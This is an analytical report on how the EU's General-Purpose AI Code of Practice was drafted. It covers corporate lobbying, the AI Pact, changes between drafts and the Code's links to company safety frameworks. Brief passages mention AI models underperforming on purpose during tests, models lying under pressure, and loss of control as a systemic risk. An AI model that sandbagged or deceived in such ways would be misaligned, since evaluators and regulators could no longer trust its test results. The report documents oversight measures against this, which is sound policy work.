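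The two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They announced their complaint for 4 June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on GPAI models, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Ombudsman had handled a similar case in 2020, when Emily O'Reilly, who then held the office, examined the Commission's decision to hire the asset manager BlackRock for a study on environmental and social factors in bank supervision. She found that the Commission should have checked more carefully for a conflict of interest, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*.

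The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint about Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS. In a separate case, the Ombudsman publicly asked the Commission for more clarity after a member of the European Parliament pointed to possible discrepancies between the Code and the Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

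The consultants' role has little to do with early pledges. Accenture is on the Commission's list of Pact signatories, but Wavestone and CEPS are not. And the AI Office hired the consortium under a framework contract from 2022, the year before Breton announced the Pact.

### Did Pact signatories get in more easily?

To be invited to the workshops, a company had to assess itself against the Act's definition of a GPAI provider and supply evidence. The AI Office's call does not mention the Pact. Applications closed a month before the first companies signed the Pact, so signing it could not have been a condition for applying.

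The AI Office probably did not favour Pact signatories when it sent out invitations, although it could have, since the first workshop took place four weeks after the signing. *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Pact at its launch, while Apple, Meta and Anthropic did not. Agence Europe noted that the French provider Mistral was also missing from the signatories. Corporate Europe Observatory names all eight companies as invited to or involved in the workshops.

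| Company | Signed the Pact at launch | On the Commission's 2026 Pact list | Reported in provider workshops | Signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple | No | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | No |

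The four absentees can hardly have got their invitations by signing the Pact late. Companies could sign at any time until the Act fully applied, and Meta said in September 2024 that it might join later, but none of the four is on the European Commission's current list. The list gives no joining dates, but that matters only for the companies on it.

Corporate Europe Observatory also names Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Finnish company Silo AI in connection with the workshops. None of the three is on the Pact list, so seven of the eleven companies that Corporate Europe Observatory names are not Pact signatories. Its report relies on a leaked or otherwise unofficial list, but MLex's *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice* separately reported that Meta, the most prominent of the seven, was invited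 to the closed-door workshop in October 2024, along with OpenAI and Google.

Access to the provider workshops depended on being a provider of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, not on signing the Pact. Porsche, Booking.com and Brittany Ferries are all on the Pact list. Under the call, a company like these could apply to join the plenary if it built products on someone else's model, but it could attend the workshops only if it was a GPAI provider itself. Corporate Europe Observatory, which usually treats business as a single privileged side, counts representatives of European corporations and small firms among the 350 organisations without access to the workshops.

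The European Commission lists 21 companies as having signed the whole Code, and nine of them are also on the Pact list. All four Pact signatories in the table signed the Code, compared with two of the four companies that did not sign the Pact. That difference is too small to mean much, and it may only show that companies comfortable with one voluntary scheme are more comfortable with another. A company's willingness to sign can also change. Meta refused both the Pact and the Code but has since committed to the separate code on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission.

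Providers did not need to join the Pact to promise or withhold a Code signature either. The self-assessment that got a provider into the workshops also entitled it to state, at the closing plenary, whether it would "envisage to use the Code". In October 2024, Meta and Apple could offer the prospect of signing as much as Google could.

The comparison is small and biased, because Corporate Europe Observatory names companies that were on the list of invitees, so a provider that stayed out of the Pact and was not invited would not appear. One way to avoid this bias is to start with the companies that the press noticed were missing from the Pact. These are the four in the table, TikTok, which Cuthbertson mentions, and X, which Bustamante (2024) adds in *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*. Four of the six were reportedly invited. It is unknown whether the other two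 were, because the campaigners name only about half of the US companies on the list and few of the rest.

All eight companies in the table also had the same outcome, so the table can't show whether the AI Office treated some better than others once they had access to the drafting. If the chairs had spent twice as long answering Pact signatories as answering Meta and Apple, every cell would be the same. Even full minutes might not help much, since the Chatham House Rule would keep speakers' names out of them.

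Private meetings are a better place to look for a smaller advantage. Google's complaint about the process came up in one, and the company had discussed the Pact with Breton more than a year before signing it. Counting each provider's meetings with the Commission before and after September 2024 could show whether Pact signatories' access grew more than other providers' or was already greater.

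## What changed between drafts and why

The drafts are good evidence of whether providers' extra time with the chairs changed the text, because the chairs added notes explaining what they had altered and which objections they were answering. Most of the notes refer to "stakeholders" in general, but a few mention providers specifically.

Large companies objected to all three of the provisions in the table. Two became weaker and one survived.

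| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks | On the list | Off the list; providers "may choose" to assess it | Off the list, but providers must consider it |
| Copyright checks on other parties' datasets | Included | Check copyright status and lawful access | Ask whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No check |
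| External evaluation before release | Included, with little detail | Required in two situations | Required unless a similar model is already considered safe | Required, with much the same exception |

### Discrimination as a systemic risk

The first draft named six kinds of systemic risk. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* and Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* both list large-scale discrimination among them, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over autonomous models.

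In December 2024 the chairs shortened the list to five and kept discrimination on it. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two examples of such discrimination. Organisations might use a biased model to make important decisions about many people, or developers might build many products on such a model and pass its bias on to all of them. The chairs excluded deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression.

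A place on the list mattered because, for each risk they identified, providers would have had to set a level they considered unacceptable and explain how they would keep the model below it. A second group, "additional risks for consideration", included privacy infringements and other threats to fundamental rights. Providers only had to consider these when looking for further systemic risks.

Google and Microsoft both asked for discrimination to be moved to the weaker group, in confidential papers for member states. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw the papers, reports that the wording was identical and concludes that the two competitors had coordinated on minute details of the Code. But they may have copied from a common source, such as a trade association's draft. Either way, the matching text is evidence of how the companies lobbied, not of whether the chairs saw the request or agreed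 with it.

As the two companies had asked, the chairs cut the list to four risks in March 2025 and put non-discrimination among "other types of risks for potential consideration". In a note in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they said they had focused the list on risks specific to the most capable models. They considered some of the dropped risks serious but "better addressed" through other laws, such as data protection law, or through the Act's own rules on AI systems.

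This reasoning has some merit. By definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can discriminate too. A tool that sorts CVs also falls under the Act's high-risk rules whichever model it runs on. But those rules mainly cover the tool, not the model underneath. If a popular model is biased against some group, hundreds of companies may build that bias into their products, and each would have to find it separately. They might lack the information to do so, because under the December draft providers would have told the AI Office, but not companies building on the model, how they dealt with bias in their training data.

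The digital-rights organisation CDT rejected the chairs' argument in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that existing EU laws do not adequately address the risks general-purpose models pose to fundamental rights unless the Code adds specific protections. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, providers now had to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

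The chairs said in December that they had used the legal definition to choose their five risks, and that definition had not changed since. They must have either changed their minds about discrimination or not examined it closely the first time. They may not have examined it closely, because they had warned that parts of the December draft might be unchanged only because they had not yet addressed them.

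The final text did not restore discrimination to the list of specified risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies the same four risks as the March draft: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. But the chairs strengthened the requirements for considering other risks. Providers must compile a list of other risks that could be systemic, and they "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes non-discrimination. They must also describe this process in their model report to the AI Office. A provider can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but the AI Office can see how it reached that conclusion.

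### Copyright checks on other parties' datasets

Providers collect some training data with their own web crawlers and get the rest elsewhere, including from public datasets that others have compiled. The first draft already asked for policies on "upstream" copyright compliance, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

Under the December draft, a provider acquiring a private dataset would make reasonable efforts to get assurances from the supplier about the material's copyright status, whether the supplier had lawful access to it, and whether its use fell within a copyright exception. The provider would then assess whether those assurances were plausible. If they were insufficient, or if the dataset was public, the provider would read the dataset's description and inspect random samples. The chairs said providers did not have to check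 every work.

Google and Microsoft told member states that the draft's copyright measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. The second complaint overstated the dataset check, which required reasonable efforts and some record-keeping but did not change who has to prove an infringement in court. But the records could have helped an author suing a provider, so the companies had something to lose. The employers' federation BusinessEurope told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter for the Code.

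By March, the only question left for providers was whether the crawlers that collected material in the dataset had obeyed robots.txt. They would make reasonable efforts to find out, which could mean checking the supplier's website or asking the supplier.

Under the December draft, a provider using a public dataset that contained thousands of pirated novels would have had to sample it and assess whether its compilers had complied with copyright law. Under the March draft, the provider could have asked about robots.txt without looking at any of the novels. Open Future, a non-profit organisation, said that the March draft would leave the downloading of pirated books outside the Code altogether. Copyright law would still apply to such books, but authors would have to find out themselves that their work had been used.

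The final Copyright chapter has no dataset check. It drops the March draft's question about robots.txt, which leaves five measures instead of six. This provision therefore changed in the companies' favor twice, the second time after March.

The December draft contained both a prohibition on copyright-infringing uses of a model and a separate promise of "best efforts" to stop models from reproducing works they had been trained on. The March draft kept the prohibition, except for open-source models, and reduced "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts". Corporate Europe Observatory's report gives the impression that the measures were weakened more uniformly, because it says the prohibition became a promise of reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output.

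Another measure that the companies opposed survived in a different form. The December draft committed providers to reasonable efforts to ensure they had lawful access to the works they mined. In March, the chairs replaced this with a flat promise not to get around paywalls and similar barriers, plus reasonable efforts to avoid piracy sites that a court or public authority had recognised as such. The new version covers fewer situations but is clearer about paywalls. The final Code still limits crawling to lawfully accessible material.

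### Independent external evaluation

Companies also objected to letting outsiders test their models before release. After the first draft, some participants had asked for stricter requirements on external assessment, while others thought it should be voluntary. The chairs recorded that providers in particular worried that there were too few qualified evaluators, that the requirement could turn into approval before release, and that it might be unnecessary and onerous.

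The December draft was a compromise. Providers would need external assessors only if they could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if they lacked the expertise to assess it themselves. If they searched in good faith and found nobody suitable, they could rely on their own assessment and explain why. The chairs also pointed out that providers would be free to disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

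In March the chairs made external assessment the default for every systemic risk the provider had identified, unless the model was derived from one already assessed as safe or was at least as safe as another model on the market. In return, providers had until November 2025 to find assessors, could reject any who would not protect trade secrets, and did not have to use the AI Office.

The final text kept the external evaluation requirement. Under the exception as Samwald and colleagues define it, a provider can skip external evaluation of a given risk only if the model scores at most negligibly higher than a safe reference model on relevant tests and nothing else suggests a materially greater risk. The models that matter most, those clearly more capable than their predecessors, would normally not qualify.

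A provider may also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds no one qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The final text requires outsiders only to test the model, whereas the March draft also required them to carry out the wider assessment of its risks.

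After release, however, the final Code gives outsiders more than the March draft did. Providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. They must also provide the model's written reasoning where it exists, which the March draft did not mention. The same exception for similarly safe models applies. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

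Other changes in the March draft also tightened some requirements and loosened others. Providers would have to keep records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12, and the chairs set fixed reporting deadlines. But providers would have to publish their safety frameworks and model reports only where this was necessary to assess or reduce risk, whereas the December draft had generally required publication. The chairs also dropped all the performance indicators, which some participants had mistaken for compulsory requirements.

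### What could explain the changes

The sequence of changes on discrimination and datasets is consistent with lobbying by large companies, which objected to the text before it changed in their favor. But they also objected to external assessment, and the March draft changed against their wishes there. Other participants commented too. The European Commission's third draft reports 336 responses to the second, and some of these may have made the same requests for other reasons. A full set of the responses would show how many participants wanted discrimination off the list and what arguments they used.

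Companies also argued that the drafts went beyond the Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19*, written by lawyers outside the large providers, likewise observed that the first draft introduced obligations not included in the Act. The chairs gave alignment with the Act as their reason for limiting publication, and they dropped a duty to document a model's number of users partly because the Act did not require it.

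The legal argument explains the dataset check quite well. Article 53 singles out only one element of a copyright policy, respect for rightsholders' opt-outs. That is roughly what remained of the check in March, since robots.txt is a common way to opt out. But the legal argument explains external evaluation badly. Article 55 requires providers to test their models but does not say that outsiders must do it. For that, the chairs relied on their reading of a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the beginning of the Act. If going beyond the Act's articles had been enough to get a provision removed, this one should have been at risk.

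Political pressure grew during the same months. In February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and fines on US technology companies. At the same summit Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the Code a week earlier. The Commission had turned towards deregulation more generally and dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

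The February events came early enough to affect the March draft, but the most direct American intervention came too late. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter at the end of April calling the Code excessively burdensome. By then, discrimination was already off the list. The letter could have influenced the final text, which dropped the dataset check. But that text also kept external evaluation and strengthened the wording on discrimination, so American pressure did not produce a general retreat.

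Deregulation explains the Code's simpler format better than it explains the Code's treatment of particular risks. It cannot easily explain why one draft both removed discrimination and made external assessment the default. Some doubts about the risk list also predated the February summit. In the December draft, the AI Office had already suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for companies that did not sign.

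Member states could have carried the companies' requests to the chairs. Google and Microsoft sent their papers to member states, and the chairs met national representatives through the AI Board. But receiving a paper is weak evidence of a ministry's position, and Corporate Europe Observatory does not report that any government took up the request on discrimination. Minutes of the AI Board's discussions might show whether one did.

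Civil society groups probably helped some provisions survive. The chairs noted in December that participants other than providers continued to insist on mandatory external testing. After the March draft, civil society organisations wrote to Virkkunen to protest that protections against discrimination and other abuses of fundamental rights had become voluntary, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern". The wording on discrimination was firmer in the final version. The timing is consistent with their influence, although the chairs could have made the change for their own reasons.

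Authors' organisations campaigned hard on copyright but did not save the dataset check. How strongly companies objected may have made the difference. Someone at a non-profit who followed the negotiations told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Companies won the most on copyright, where, by this account, they also objected most strongly. Three provisions are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if drafters were worried about companies walking away.

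### The leverage of an unsigned code

The Code was voluntary, so it needed signatures. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the large providers the Code would be "a joke", and that officials therefore wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the same argument publicly in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a think tank. They wrote that some people in the EU had made Big Tech signatures "the currency of the Code's success", and that this allowed providers to weaken the text by threatening not to sign.

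The bargaining power a company gets from threatening to refuse the Code depends on what it would have to do if it refused. The Act binds non-signatories too, so the company would still have to show that its own methods comply. The following example uses invented costs to illustrate how this affects bargaining.

| | Sign the Code | Comply another way |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that the Act requires | 50 | 50 |
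| Further measures in the Code | 10 | 0 |
| Proving that other methods are adequate | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 65 |

This company will sign, because signing costs 5 less than refusing. If the drafters add a dataset check that costs 10 and that the Act does not require, signing costs 70 while refusing still costs 65, so the company's threat to refuse becomes believable. The drafters can keep the signature by deleting the check or by cutting its cost below 5. If they instead clarify a duty that every provider has under the Act, and this also costs 10, signing and refusing both cost 10 more and the company still signs.

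Refusing to sign is therefore a strong threat only against the parts of a code that go beyond the law. This gives companies a practical reason to insist that a draft exceeds the Act, whatever the merits of the legal argument. It also helps explain why the check on datasets shrank in March and then disappeared. External evaluation may have been less of a burden for the leading companies, because some already used outside testers under their own safety frameworks.

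Political considerations can make refusing to sign more attractive than it would seem from these costs alone. Nemitz and Oueslati write that US companies also refused in order to show support for their government, which was increasingly hostile to European digital rules. A company with that motive might refuse even a code that was easy to follow, and changing the text would not persuade it to sign.

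### Meta, xAI and the final weeks

Meta was the most open opponent. In a confidential lobby paper on the December draft, it called the text "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, while Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign.

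Drafters have a reason to improve the text for a company that will sign if they do, but not for one that has ruled out signing. Nemitz and Oueslati think Meta had ruled it out, and point out that it refused months before there was a final text to judge. Meta did not sign, even though the chairs had by then removed the dataset check and taken discrimination off the list, so if those changes were meant to win it over, they failed.

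xAI's decision was more selective. By signing only the Safety and Security chapter, it accepted external evaluation but not the copyright measures. That is consistent with the insider's remark that copyright was the harder fight, but a single company's choice can have many causes. It does show that companies could refuse the Code one chapter at a time. A provider that objected only to the copyright measures could threaten to withhold that signature without giving up the benefits of the safety chapter.

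Google also cast doubt on its participation early in 2025 but eventually signed the whole Code. Its threat was a more useful bargaining tool than Meta's refusal because a better text could still persuade Google to sign.

The last stage of drafting was the least open. Participants sent their final comments at the end of March, and the chairs then worked on the text for more than three months. On 30 June, ten days before publication, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Other participants had last seen a draft in March.

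Companies that see the text at that point have a considerable advantage, because they can say which sentence would stop them from signing, while everyone else has to guess what is still in dispute. But Nemitz and Oueslati, writing in an opinion article, do not name the companies that attended, give dates for the meetings or identify any sentence that changed as a result. The dataset check disappeared between March and July, so the meetings could have been the cause, but so could the comments from March or the American letter from April. Comparing the version that the companies saw with the one published on 10 July would narrow this down, because if the check was already missing from the version they saw, the meetings did not remove it.

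The Commission also had leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that it could adopt the Code without the companies' signatures, perhaps in a stricter version, and make it the official measure of compliance. The AI Omnibus had not yet removed that power, and the Commission could also fall back on its own common rules. Nemitz and Oueslati also predicted that US courts might treat a company that ignored the Code as negligent if its model caused harm. If so, companies would have a reason to follow the Code whether or not they signed it.

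They also warned officials not to take complaints at face value. Google once said it could not handle requests to remove search results under the EU's right to erasure, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Car makers have repeatedly called new emission limits unworkable and then met them. These examples suggest that some of the providers' threats were bluffs, though they do not show which ones.

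### Did holding out pay more than pledging early?

The final text doesn't show whether signing the AI Pact gave firms more influence, because every provider got the same text. Google signed the Pact in September 2024 and later questioned whether it would sign the Code. Microsoft signed the Pact and made the same request on discrimination, but there are no reports that it threatened not to sign the Code. Meta signed neither the Pact nor the Code. All three benefited equally when discrimination was removed from the list, and Meta could also have used the shorter Copyright chapter if it had signed the Code.

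Evidence about officials' motives suggests that companies gained more influence by holding out than by pledging early. People who followed the process describe officials making concessions to win signatures on the Code. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor Nemitz and Oueslati mention the Pact as a reason for any concession. Companies that joined the Pact at its launch had signed it before drafting of the Code began, so they could not trade that signature for better wording. Any company could still bargain with its signature on the Code until July 2025, and the Commission badly wanted those signatures.

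This argument supports threatening to refuse more strongly than it supports actually refusing. Once the Code was final, Meta's refusal could not change its wording, and the company had to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Meta may still gain from having shown that it was serious about refusing. The March draft noted that companies would have to sign any update to the Code, so the AI Office will need their signatures again when it revises the text.

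## What the drafters learned from company safety practice

Bargaining over signatures may explain some of what the chairs cut from the Code, but they also needed material to put in it. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't say how. A few AI companies had already written policies describing how they meant to do this. The Safety and Security chapter has much the same structure as those policies, so it is the best place in the Code to look for expertise transfer.

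### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold, a promise that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes as a strong pre-commitment. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

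The AI Pact left out general-purpose models, but the Seoul commitments dealt with the same subject as the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Of the early pledges, the Seoul commitments are the most likely to have served as a template for the Code.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released detailed policies before the Seoul commitments, according to METR's 2024 paper of the same title. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that the commitments drew on those three policies.

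The drafters had few other examples when they began work on the Code in September 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks that month. Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories had promised a framework but not yet published it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the later frameworks in 2025. The chairs had already produced two drafts by then.

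Three companies could offer the drafters a template because they had written one before they signed anything at Seoul. This selection effect suggests that their influence came from doing the work early. Signing may still have helped, because governments endorsed the three companies' policies at the summit. The Act tells the AI Office to take international approaches into account, and Samwald and colleagues cite that instruction as one basis for their list of specified risks.

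### From company frameworks to the Code

Safety frameworks rely on what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have a certain capability. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to show that the model could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that most attackers could not steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

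OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

The Code prescribes the same sequence. The provider defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards each tier requires, tests the model, and goes ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. METR identified nine common elements in the twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025, and all nine have a counterpart in the Code.

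| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 | Counterpart in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | A security goal and a list of specific safeguards |
| Safeguards against misuse | 12 | Safeguards that hold up against people trying to get round them |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | No release unless the provider finds the risks acceptable |
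| Conditions for halting development | 8 | The same rule for development |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Testers who can at least match likely misusers |
| Set times for testing | 9 | Lighter tests throughout, and a full assessment before release |
| Accountability | 12 | Defined responsibilities at every level of the company |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | A review at least every twelve months |

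These counts date from five months after the Code came out, by which time companies had revised several frameworks, so the counts alone cannot show what the chairs had to work from. But METR had found the same elements in the three policies it examined in August 2024, before drafting began.

The chairs required more than the least demanding version of each element. Only seven of the twelve frameworks commit the company to bringing out everything a model can do during testing, but the Code requires this of every signatory. This matters because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers must also guard against models underperforming on purpose.

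On security, the Code is more detailed than most of the frameworks. It has providers keep a register of every device that stores a copy of an unreleased model's weights, encrypt those copies and check at least every six months who has access. Providers also have to defend against outside attackers who are not states. The Code describes these attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Some of the resemblance between the Code and the frameworks probably comes from a shared source, a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on securing model weights. Google DeepMind and the AI company Magic both built on it, and the Code refers providers to it.

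The Code's list of specified risks partly overlaps with the companies' lists. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons in some form. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's cover harmful manipulation, the fourth risk on the Code's list, and Google DeepMind's current version dates from September 2025, after the Code. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks list unlawful discrimination. The chairs removed it from the Code's list, so on this point the Code covers less than some companies had volunteered.

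By the summer of 2025, the Code was also influencing company practice. METR (2025) published a model framework for developers to adapt, based mainly on the Code and less on existing company policies. An older version used the chairs' third draft. A framework that a company wrote or revised after March 2025 may therefore resemble the Code because the company had read it.

### Duties with little precedent

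The Code goes furthest beyond company practice on reporting to a regulator. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that sixteen companies shared non-public safety information with a government. They found it for only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reports that OpenAI had no written duty to tell any outside body if a model exceeded the company's unacceptable-risk threshold.

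For each model, the Code's signatories have to send the AI Office a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and gives all the relevant test results. The report also outlines how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI already compiled reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards that covered parts of this, but mainly for their own executives and boards.

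The chairs also went beyond most companies on internal oversight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. A provider can satisfy the Code's measure on responsibilities by having a board committee oversee risk management, an executive from outside research and product development monitor it, and someone such as a head of internal audit check it. The drafters could not have learned this from most AI companies, but banks and nuclear operators have long had similar arrangements.

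Incident reporting is not among METR's nine common elements either. The duty comes from the Act, and the Code sets the deadlines. A provider has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm. Company promises were looser and could change quickly. In February 2025 xAI's draft framework committed it to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August the company said only that it "may" do so.

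External evaluation is a less clear case. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the Code's requirement with what eight companies had each done for a recent model. OpenAI named nine outside organisations that had tested GPT-5, and Anthropic named two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind and xAI reported outside testing but did not name the testers. The Chinese developer Z.ai had worked with a state research academy. The paper mentions no such testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

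Leading companies already used outside evaluators, but on their own terms. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any evaluator before release was between two and three weeks, whereas the Code treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most tests. OpenAI also had the final say over which of the evaluators' findings went into its own published account of the model. Under the Code, providers pass any available outside reports to the AI Office, and evaluators control their publication. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined promised that outsiders could write their reports without interference. The companies thus provided evidence that external evaluation was feasible, and the chairs made this optional practice a duty.

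### Did companies do what they had promised?

A framework is a good model for a rule only if it is sound and the company follows it. Wang and colleagues tested whether companies kept an earlier set of promises. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, another eight companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as adversarial testing, the security of model weights and public reporting.

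The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, making 480 items to score across the sixteen companies. Two researchers scored every item independently, using what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the items, and the team then settled the rest. The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent.

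Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the security of model weights, and the average score was about 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but with eleven zeros and no full marks the average can't be higher than 21.) A year later, eleven of the twelve safety frameworks had a passage on protecting weights. The two sets of companies overlap only partly, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security arrangements, but a promise in a framework is still weak evidence that the protection exists.

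The study also found that the first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, while the later September group averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. They could not tell how much signing had changed any company's behaviour.

The record on the Seoul commitments is similar. When the frameworks fell due in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the commitments, found that most of the sixteen companies had not fully met them. By the end of that year, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework and six, including Mistral, had published nothing. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework was about AI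 that runs on its devices.

The frameworks that did appear were thin by the standards of other dangerous industries. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational and that they helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They scored what companies promised in these documents, so a company with good practices but a vague framework would do badly.

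Two of the weaknesses they found matter especially for anyone copying the frameworks. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on saying how much risk they would tolerate, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

The Code corrects the first weakness by requiring providers to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and to consider risks beyond the four specified ones. It only partly corrects the second, because the risk tiers must be measurable but each provider chooses where to set them. xAI, for instance, would accept a model for release if it was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test of whether models lie under pressure. This limit is measurable but very lenient. Under the Code, xAI would have to justify it to the AI Office,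 but would not have to start from a stricter one.

Some companies also loosened their frameworks after publishing them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but it dropped that commitment in the August version. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that could substantially accelerate AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In September 2025 the company kept the threshold but removed the number. Both changes came after the Code's publication, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either. The Code now requires providers to include a log of what changed and why with every update, which would have helped in both cases.

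Newer scores are better but not high. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded the safety frameworks of nine companies. The best received a B−, and two received an F. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. According to Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

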